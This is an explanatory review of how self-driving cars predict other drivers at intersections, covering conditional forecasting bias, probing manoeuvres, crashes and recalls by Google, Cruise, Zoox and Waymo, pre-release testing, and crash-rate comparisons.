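In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), small personal vehicles travelled in pairs. Under one rule, each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, so both waited. In clockwise runs, stalls rose from none to 0.42 per run. Two self-driving cars with the same software could get stuck the same way at a four-way stop, unless the software includes a tie-breaking rule.

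Mustafa and colleagues also object to game-theoretic planning because the computation grows rapidly with the number of vehicles and because people do not consistently choose what is best for them, especially when they are distracted or have misjudged a speed.

### Forecasts conditioned on the car's plan

An ego-conditioned forecast predicts what others will do if the self-driving car (the "ego" vehicle) takes a given action. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) made this its own prediction task. The planner gets a forecast for each candidate path, so it can compare how drivers would respond if the car waited or went.

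A forecaster that generates trajectories step by step needs little change to predict how another driver will react to the self-driving car's plan, because the software can make the simulated car follow that plan. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does this with a learned model of human drivers, so each vehicle can react at every step to what the others have just done. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), giving the network the car's plan improved its forecasts by about 10 per cent. When the plan was to pass first, the network predicted that the other vehicle would yield.

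That last result is also the main worry. The review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that planners with ego-conditioned forecasts drive more aggressively than planners without them. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) explain that this happens because the model learns from cars that usually chose to go when the other driver was already giving way.

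Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 encounters in which a human wants to turn left and an oncoming driver yields in 100 of them. The human turns first in 95 of those 100, and in only 5 of the other 900. The oncoming driver therefore yielded in 95 of the 100 encounters in which the human turned first, so a model trained on this data would predict a 95 per cent chance of yielding when the human turns first. But a self-driving car that turned first in all 1,000 encounters would meet 900 drivers who had not meant to yield. Some would brake in time, but the records contain hardly any evidence of how many.

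Tang and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths met. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, and the robot planned to accelerate hard and go first. A forecast conditioned on the whole plan, which in effect treated the human as knowing the plan in advance, implied that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers ran the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than forecast.

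They then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, an existing forecaster, using the nuScenes recordings. They gave it the car's actual movements over the next six seconds and measured how much each two-second part improved its forecasts of other vehicles over the first two seconds. The car's movements after those two seconds should not help, because nobody can react to movements that have not happened yet. But they accounted for nearly two-fifths of the improvement in average displacement error. The effect disappeared when they blocked this later information from reaching the forecasts. On a standard score based on the likelihood of the real paths, the flawed version did 13 per cent better than a forecaster without the car's plan, and the corrected version did only 5 per cent better. A model can therefore score better on recordings while being more dangerous to plan with.

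Generating the future step by step, with each movement depending only on earlier ones, removes that source of bias, but some bias may remain. For example, a human driver in the recordings may have begun to turn because the oncoming driver flashed his headlights, a signal the dataset does not include. The model then learns that drivers tend to yield once a car starts to turn, and it makes the same forecast for a self-driving car that started without such a signal.

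To address the criticism of overconfidence, Mustafa and colleagues average over several possible reactions to each plan. If a model gives an 80 per cent chance that the driver yields when the car goes, a planner that considers only the most likely reaction will treat the turn as safe, while one that averages will account for the 20 per cent chance that the driver keeps coming, and wait. Averaging does not help if the model has learned from biased records that 99 per cent of drivers yield when the true share is 80 per cent.

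### Edging forward to find out

A car can also act to learn what the driver will do, which researchers call probing. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) taught a simulated car to enter the intersection before an unprotected left turn, then turn or wait depending on how the oncoming driver responded. They compared it with planners that used other assumptions, testing each on 30 left turns.

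| Planner | Completed the turn | Completed it as fast as an expert, with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence on the other driver | 30 | 0 |
| Assumes the other driver will do what its plan requires | 30 | 9 |
| Enters, watches and then decides | 29 | 28 |

The planner in the top row was frozen in the mild sense, because it always let the oncoming vehicle pass, even when the driver would have yielded. The planner in the middle row had a near-collision every time the driver did not yield. Rhinehart and colleagues scripted the simulated driver to decide whether to yield once the car had entered the intersection, and they trained their model on similar scripted encounters. When the car edged forward, the driver therefore always responded in a way the model had learned to interpret. Real drivers may respond less clearly.

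In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues tested a planner that probes without being told to. It makes many random variations of its current plan, groups similar ones and uses its reduced SMART forecaster to generate several reactions to each group. It penalizes each variation for leaving the route, for driving at the wrong speed and for the estimated chance of a collision, with a heavy extra penalty if that chance passes a limit. The planner then averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with low penalties, carries out the first step of the resulting plan and repeats the process.

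Probing results from the collision estimate. If the car hangs back, the other driver yields in some forecasts and goes in others. If the car moves up assertively, the driver may yield in more of them, which lowers the estimated risk of continuing. Each variation is a fixed path, so the estimate doesn't account for the car's ability to stop if the driver doesn't yield. Rhinehart and colleagues' planner accounts for this ability because its plan specifies different actions for different responses.

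Mustafa and colleagues compared the planner with four others that used the same forecaster and planning method, so any differences in their results should come from how each one used the forecasts. For each planner, they simulated 20 unprotected left turns across dense traffic whose drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| How the planner used the forecasts | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
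| Several reactions to each candidate path, with probabilities that change along the path (their method) | 0% | 5% |
| Forecasts made without regard to the car's plan | 5% | 15% |
| Reactions to the previous plan only | 5% | 10% |
| Only the most likely reaction to each candidate path | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions to each candidate path, with fixed probabilities | 10% | 30% |

With 20 runs, 5 per cent is a single run, so the collision column shows no collisions against one or two. If two planners were equally safe, a gap as wide as none against two would occur by chance about half the time. The widest gap in deadlocks, one against six, would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The new planner was also hardly faster than the one that ignored the car's influence, averaging 2.62 metres per second against 2.60.

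The merging tests support the same conclusion a little more strongly. When the car joined a road from an on-ramp, the new planner had no collisions, while the others collided in 10 to 25 per cent of 20 runs. In lane changes, the new planner completed 75 per cent of its merges, against 37.5 to 62.5 per cent for the others. The paper also reports 20 runs for the lane changes, but percentages such as 37.5 and 56.25 are impossible with 20 runs, though possible with 16.

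A simulation of this size can show that the method works and reveal serious faults in the alternatives, but it cannot show that the method is safe enough for real streets. By the rule of three, demonstrating a collision rate below one in 10,000 turns would take 30,000 turns without a collision. The simulated drivers also followed a formula with a setting for cooperativeness, so road tests, rather than more simulated runs, are needed to find out whether people respond to a nudge from a driverless car in the same way.

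### How people drive around self-driving cars

In an interview transcribed in Alabama Public Radio's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together in San Francisco, the Waymo used to always let the human go first. People do not always follow the rule that the car on the right goes first, and the more assertive driver usually goes.

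A driver who knows this has good reason to go out of turn, and if enough drivers do, the car's caution makes its forecasts of being cut off come true. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, compares the old Waymo to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of. Her evidence is what residents, a police officer and the company told her, so it shows that people noticed the deference but not how often drivers exploited it. Measuring that would require comparing how often drivers go out of turn ahead of a Waymo and ahead of an ordinary car at the same stops.

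Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley describes a Waymo that, at a four-way stop with several lanes, set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A pedestrian told her that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, and that those rules sometimes conflict.

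Waymo reported in Bindley's article that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. It has since published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, estimating that at least 841 people avoided injuries. These figures show that the cars have kept their overall safety advantage while becoming more assertive. They cannot show whether assertiveness at intersections has made crashes there more or less common, because they combine older and newer software, and assertive moments with ordinary driving.

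Drivers who learned that a Waymo always waits will take some time to learn that it may now go. Records from before the change will understate how often people stop for one, so forecasts of how people react to a self-driving car need new data whenever its driving style changes noticeably.

### Whether probing is acceptable

One argument for probing is that human drivers already do it. A driver who pulls forward to wait for a left turn, as the City of Fort Collins allows, also shows the oncoming driver that she wants to turn. A self-driving car that never probed would have the long waits that worst-case planning causes.

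A self-driving car that nudges forward to see whether an oncoming driver will yield is testing someone who has not agreed to it and may have priority. With no one in the car's driver's seat, the oncoming driver can't use eye contact to find out whether the car will wait. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models human drivers as trusting others to follow the rules until they see a violation, and then allowing for anything the other vehicle could physically do. If that is right, a nudge that looks like a violation may make the oncoming driver brake hard or swerve instead of calmly yielding, and the driver behind may not be ready for either.

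When a car creeps forward to test whether an oncoming driver will yield, much depends on its position. At 1.5 metres per second, with a half-second response and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 1.1 metres to stop. If it begins its last creep at least that far from the edge of the oncoming lane, it can stop before entering the lane, and the other driver can ignore it without having to brake. If its nose enters the lane when he is 60 metres away at 15 metres per second, he must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction. At 30 metres he must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, so the car is forcing him to yield rather than testing whether he will. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule that right of way is given, not taken, makes the same distinction.

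Even if the car stays out of the lane, a planner that learns from other drivers' reactions will learn that careful drivers give way, and a large fleet could come to push hardest against the most considerate people. A company could limit this by capping how hard its cars may make any other driver brake, and by recording how hard other drivers brake after each probe. Those records would also provide evidence from real roads, which 20 simulated turns cannot provide.

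## Crashes caused by wrong forecasts, and tests meant to catch them

Some evidence from real roads comes from the reports companies must make to regulators. California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, has required them nationally since 2021, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall with NHTSA, though a recall of self-driving software is usually just an update. Google, Cruise and Zoox have each described a crash in which their software wrongly forecast what another driver would do.

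### Three crashes

On 14 February 2016, Google was testing a self-driving Lexus in Mountain View, California, in the project that later became Waymo. According to Google's report to the state, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016), the car was in the far right-hand lane of El Camino Real, signalling to turn right on red. It stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. According to a later part of the report, quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016), the light turned green, traffic in the lane continued past the stationary car, and a public bus approached from behind.

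The car pulled out at 2 miles per hour to get around the sandbags, and its left front struck the side of the bus, which was travelling at 15. No one was injured. Google said its car had predicted that the bus would yield, according to CBS News' *DMV*. The company accepted some of the responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* reported that Google then adjusted the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other vehicles.

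The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022 was a form of case B. A driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn as another vehicle approached in a lane for buses and right turns. The other vehicle was travelling at about 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second), where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature, the reflexive planner, braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the car stopped mid-turn. The other driver then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

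The police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a right-turn lane. Cruise nevertheless switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area it served. It updated the software on 6 July and gradually brought the turns back. The recall covered 80 vehicles, and Cruise wrote that it had filed the notice in deference to NHTSA, which wanted the information to be public. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". Cruise concluded that the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, but did not describe the test behind that conclusion.

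Cruise also wrote that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If those turns were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such incidents is about one in 26,000 turns. The bound applies only to this kind of incident, since Cruise did not give a count of all its left-turn crashes. The total covers every turn before the update, so it may include turns made with software older than the recalled version, which was in use for less than eight weeks.

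On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox self-driving taxi in Las Vegas was travelling at more than 40 miles per hour when a passenger car edged out of a driveway at right angles to its lane. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would proceed into the taxi's lane. The taxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car once it had moved on. But the car's driver had stopped in the shoulder lane to let the taxi pass, according to Reuters reporter David Shepardson. The taxi braked hard but hit the car, injuring no one.

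Zoox paused all its driverless cars. Two days later, after simulating the situation, it concluded that the fault could occur only above 40 miles per hour and resumed service on slower roads. It found the cause on 11 April, tested a correction in simulation and in cars with human drivers, and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), describes only "an inaccurate prediction" and omits both the speed and the misplaced confidence. Those omissions matter to an engineer because a planner can allow for error when a forecast is uncertain, but is unlikely to do so when the forecast is confidently wrong.

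### How the errors differ

Google's software assumed that the bus driver would let the car pull out. That forecast depended on records of how people respond to such a move, and on who those people were. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of car drivers and 40 per cent of bus drivers let a vehicle in, and that one vehicle in 20 is a bus. A model that ignored the type of vehicle would forecast a 78 per cent chance of yielding, which is correct on average but nearly double the true rate for buses.

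Google could have found this error when choosing predictors, or by scoring the forecasts separately for each type of vehicle. Traffic researchers already had a hint of the difference, since large vehicles were more likely than cars to run red lights at the Virginia intersections. The planner could also easily have kept the car out of the bus's path until the bus was visibly slowing, because a car moving at 2 miles per hour can stop in well under a metre.

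Cruise's software relied on a driver to follow a rule. The company argued that the lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn, which treats the driver's legal duty as a forecast of what they would do. The driver's speed was evidence against that forecast. Turning right at 17.9 metres per second on a curve with a 10-metre radius would take a sideways acceleration of 32 metres per second squared, more than three times what tyres can provide. To slow to 7 metres per second, a brisk speed for the turn, the driver would have had to start braking about 45 metres before the corner at a rate of 3 metres per second squared.

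Cruise did not publish how far away the vehicle was when the software made its forecast, so outsiders cannot tell when this calculation would have ruled out a normal turn. The calculation would at least have justified splitting the probability between turning and going straight. Checking the training data would have helped too. Drivers who speed through a turn-only lane are rare, and probably rarer still in records from screened volunteers, so a model trained on such records learns that vehicles in a right-turn lane turn right.

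The Cruise car could also have judged the size of the gap at an earlier step. An oncoming vehicle 60 metres away arrives in 5.4 seconds at the 25 mph speed limit, but in 3.4 seconds at 40 mph. Once the Cruise car was partway across, it had to either stop in front of a driver who might go straight or continue towards one who might turn. It would have been better to allow for both possibilities before entering the oncoming lane.

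Zoox's forecast was overconfident. A car creeping out of a driveway at 1.5 metres per second can stop within half a metre under ordinary braking or accelerate into the road, so its speed is weak evidence of which it will do. The forecast probability that it will pull out should therefore stay close to the share of creeping drivers who do. A calibration check restricted to slow vehicles at driveways would have shown near-certain forecasts but mixed outcomes. A check of all forecasts together might have missed the error, because such vehicles are a small share of those a robotaxi encounters.

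The limit of 40 miles per hour probably reflects braking distance. With half a second to respond and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and 25 metres from 30. At the lower speed, the software may make the same wrong forecast and still have room to correct it. If so, keeping Zoox's cars on slower roads limited the harm from the error until the update, though the forecasts were still overconfident.

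### Recalls since then

Waymo and Zoox filed at least seven recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, one of which involved a misjudgement about another road user. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars yielded to a school bus but set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software could misjudge what the bus was about to do, treat the car as blocking it, and drive on to clear the way, which put children crossing the road at risk. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

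Another recall concerns intersections but not forecasts. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It filed the other recall, for entering closed freeway lanes, shortly after California barred its cars from freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Forecasts of other drivers also become less reliable when an officer directs traffic, because people then drive through red lights and stop at green ones.

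The remaining four recalls had other causes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 that might not respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA acknowledged a Waymo recall in May for driving into standing water (NHTSA, 2026) and another in June for entering closed construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

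This record is weak evidence that forecasts of other drivers have become reliable. A company files a recall after somebody notices a defect, usually because of a crash or a complaint. A wrong forecast that causes only a needless wait or a hard stop leaves no public trace.

### Testing before release

Developers use three main methods to find such faults before the public does. In log replay, they run new software on recorded drives and compare its forecasts with what other drivers then did. Replay uses real behaviour and costs little, so it works well for scoring forecasts. It is much less suited to testing a planner, because recorded drivers cannot react to what the car does.

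Scenario simulation replaces the recording with scripted road users. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the self-driving truck company Waabi that builds these scripts from plain language. In one example, similar to the Zoox crash, a car about to turn left into a driveway begins to brake when it and the tested vehicle are at set distances from the point where their paths cross, and it stops a set distance short of that point.

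A language model turns the description into a list of conditions, and a solver then searches for movements of the scripted vehicles that satisfy all of them. The solver repeats the calculation as the tested vehicle drives, so the scripted car still stops at the intended place if the tested vehicle slows. Engineers can then vary the distances and speeds to find where the software fails. On 80 descriptions, the system produced the requested situation more often than a learned alternative did. But its vehicles follow fixed paths along the lanes and don't move sideways, so it would be hard to script the driver who left the right-turn lane in San Francisco.

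Engineers can only script the situations they think of, which is one reason to build tests from real crashes. *TRACE* (2026) uses crash reports to recreate crashes in a driving simulator. Of 100 reports, 52 became usable scenarios, and 16 of those take place at intersections. Most of the rejected reports involved hills or bridges that the method could not reproduce, lacked information, or gave inconsistent locations. The scenarios come from past crashes, but self-driving cars can also fail in new ways, such as by stopping halfway through a turn.

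The third method is a trial on a closed track, with real tyres, brakes and sensors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, University of Michigan researchers and their colleagues sent a dummy car on a low robotic platform across the path of a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla stopped in all five runs, and in another five with a dummy child. Five stops out of five in each test are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent, and the researchers present the trial as a demonstration of the method.

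The researchers also drove a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving software, around an empty track while a computer simulated the traffic. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and a simulated car ran the red. The Lincoln slowed, but the two collided. This setup tests a real car's responses without endangering anybody. However, the software was given the exact positions of the simulated vehicles, so the test left out detection errors.

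Most of the assessment took place in simulation, in two parts. The first part had 14 driving tasks and 783 cases. For each task that involved a conflict with another vehicle's turn, the researchers varied the other vehicle's distance and speed, then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision. They discarded cases that were trivial or physically impossible, ran each remaining case three times, and failed the software on a task if it collided even once. The software passed six of the 14 tasks.

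The second part simulates whole journeys among drivers who make dangerous moves more often than real ones do, then corrects the result for how rare such moves are. By this estimate, Autoware.Universe crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, and the researchers note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure doesn't measure the safety of the cars now carrying passengers. The assessment is more useful for showing how particular failures happen.

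### Too timid and unsafe at once

In the unprotected left turn (case B), Autoware.Universe collided in seven of 273 runs. The researchers rated 245 of the 266 collision-free runs, or 92 per cent, as ultra-conservative on a measure based on time to collision. The overall share, about two thirds, is lower because it is based on the least cautious of several measures. In 83 per cent of the collision-free runs, the car entered the crossing area at least five seconds after the other vehicle had left it.

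All seven collisions and all 19 near-misses began with the other vehicle at most 1.64 seconds from a collision. Whenever the self-driving car had more time than that, it was cautious, waiting at least 4.2 seconds after the other vehicle had cleared the crossing area. In the collisions, the car braked at once but too gently, averaging 1.85 to 2.68 metres per second squared when it needed between 2.1 and 9.4. The researchers assumed that tyres could not manage the highest of those values. But they had discarded cases where a collision was unavoidable, so the car could probably have avoided that collision by accelerating out of the way.

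The other turning tasks show different ways of failing.

| Task in the simulation | Runs | Collisions | What the car did in the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left across an oncoming vehicle (case B) | 273 | 7 | Braked at once, but too gently |
| Go straight while an oncoming vehicle turns left (case A) | 297 | 165 | In 102 of them, held its speed for about two seconds or more, or never braked |
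| Turn right while another vehicle comes straight on | 111 | 36 | Braked, and in 34 of them had stopped by the end |
| Go straight while another vehicle turns right | 216 | 6 | Did not brake |

The researchers chose difficult cases, so a passenger would not experience these rates. The rates do show that the amount of caution depended on the situation and had little to do with the danger. Autoware.Universe waited far longer than necessary when it had to yield, yet often reacted late when it had right of way. In case A, the car avoided a collision only in runs where it happened to be slowing already when the other vehicle began to turn.

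The right turns suggest that braking can be the dangerous choice. In those turns, the car braked about hard enough to stop short of the other vehicle's path, but the two still collided, presumably because the car's front corner was already in the lane. A car that has partly entered a lane may be safer if it finishes crossing. The Cruise car also stopped in the middle of its turn, and the other vehicle hit its rear.

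Timid driving can also endanger the people behind. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after motorcyclists were injured running into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. The agency closed it in April 2025, after Zoox had recalled 258 vehicles to update their software. Zoox's cars were still under investigation for braking unnecessarily when one of them failed to brake in time in Las Vegas, less than a month before the company's next recall.

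In one simulated journey, Autoware.Universe had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through at constant speed, although that car faced a red light. The researchers traced the stop to the prediction software, which ignores signal colours, a limitation noted in Autoware's manual. A forecast that assumes constant speed makes the self-driving car wait for drivers who are about to stop, and also fails to predict that a waiting driver is about to pull out. Adding the signal colour to the forecast could reduce both errors.

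### Crash rates at intersections

The most recent figures for a driverless fleet come from Waymo's analysis of its 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives three types of crash between vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, with an injury | Human drivers, with an injury | Waymo, with an airbag deployed | Human drivers, with an airbag deployed |
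|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 15 | 404 | 12 | 241 |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 34 | 57 |
| Side to side | 12 | 68 | 3 | 23 |

Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, or about one every 18 million miles compared with one every 670,000. Waymo's count of 15 crashes is small, but chance alone does not explain the gap, because random variation in that count would still leave the reduction between about 94 and 98 per cent.

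The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo assumed 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raised the human figure accordingly. Without that adjustment, the number of expected crashes would fall from 404 to about 275, and the reduction would still be about 95 per cent. The airbag figures, which Waymo did not adjust, give the same result.

This analysis comes from a company that sells rides, so independent work matters. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did a separate analysis at IIHS, *Rise of the machines*. They read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. The reduction for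 injury crashes was 81 per cent, close to the 82 per cent that Waymo reports for all its injury crashes.

IIHS's result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes people would report to the police. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

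The most common objection, which appears in Streetsblog's title, is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on present traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if impaired and distracted drivers caused three quarters of the 404 expected intersection crashes, about 100 would remain, compared with Waymo's 15.

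It is harder to tell how much of the reduction comes from good forecasts. Waymo's comparison adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the turns they make. A self-driving taxi can make a trip safer by taking a route that avoids an unprotected left turn, without predicting other drivers any better. The analysis also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a few of the 15, or none, may have followed from a wrong forecast.

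Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, as police records do for human drivers. If a Waymo edges forward, an oncoming driver brakes hard and a third vehicle hits that driver from behind, the crash does not count against Waymo. Assertive driving at intersections could cause this kind of crash. The fleet's advantage is also smallest in crashes where its cars are hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Despite their caution, the cars are therefore hit from behind less often than human drivers, contrary to what critics of timid driving might expect, though part of the difference may come from how they brake.

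Zoox and other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that self-driving and human-driven cars have. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA and separates turns across another vehicle's path from other turns, but it cannot show how often such crashes happen. Calculating a crash rate for unprotected left turns would require companies to report how many they make, as Cruise did in 2022.
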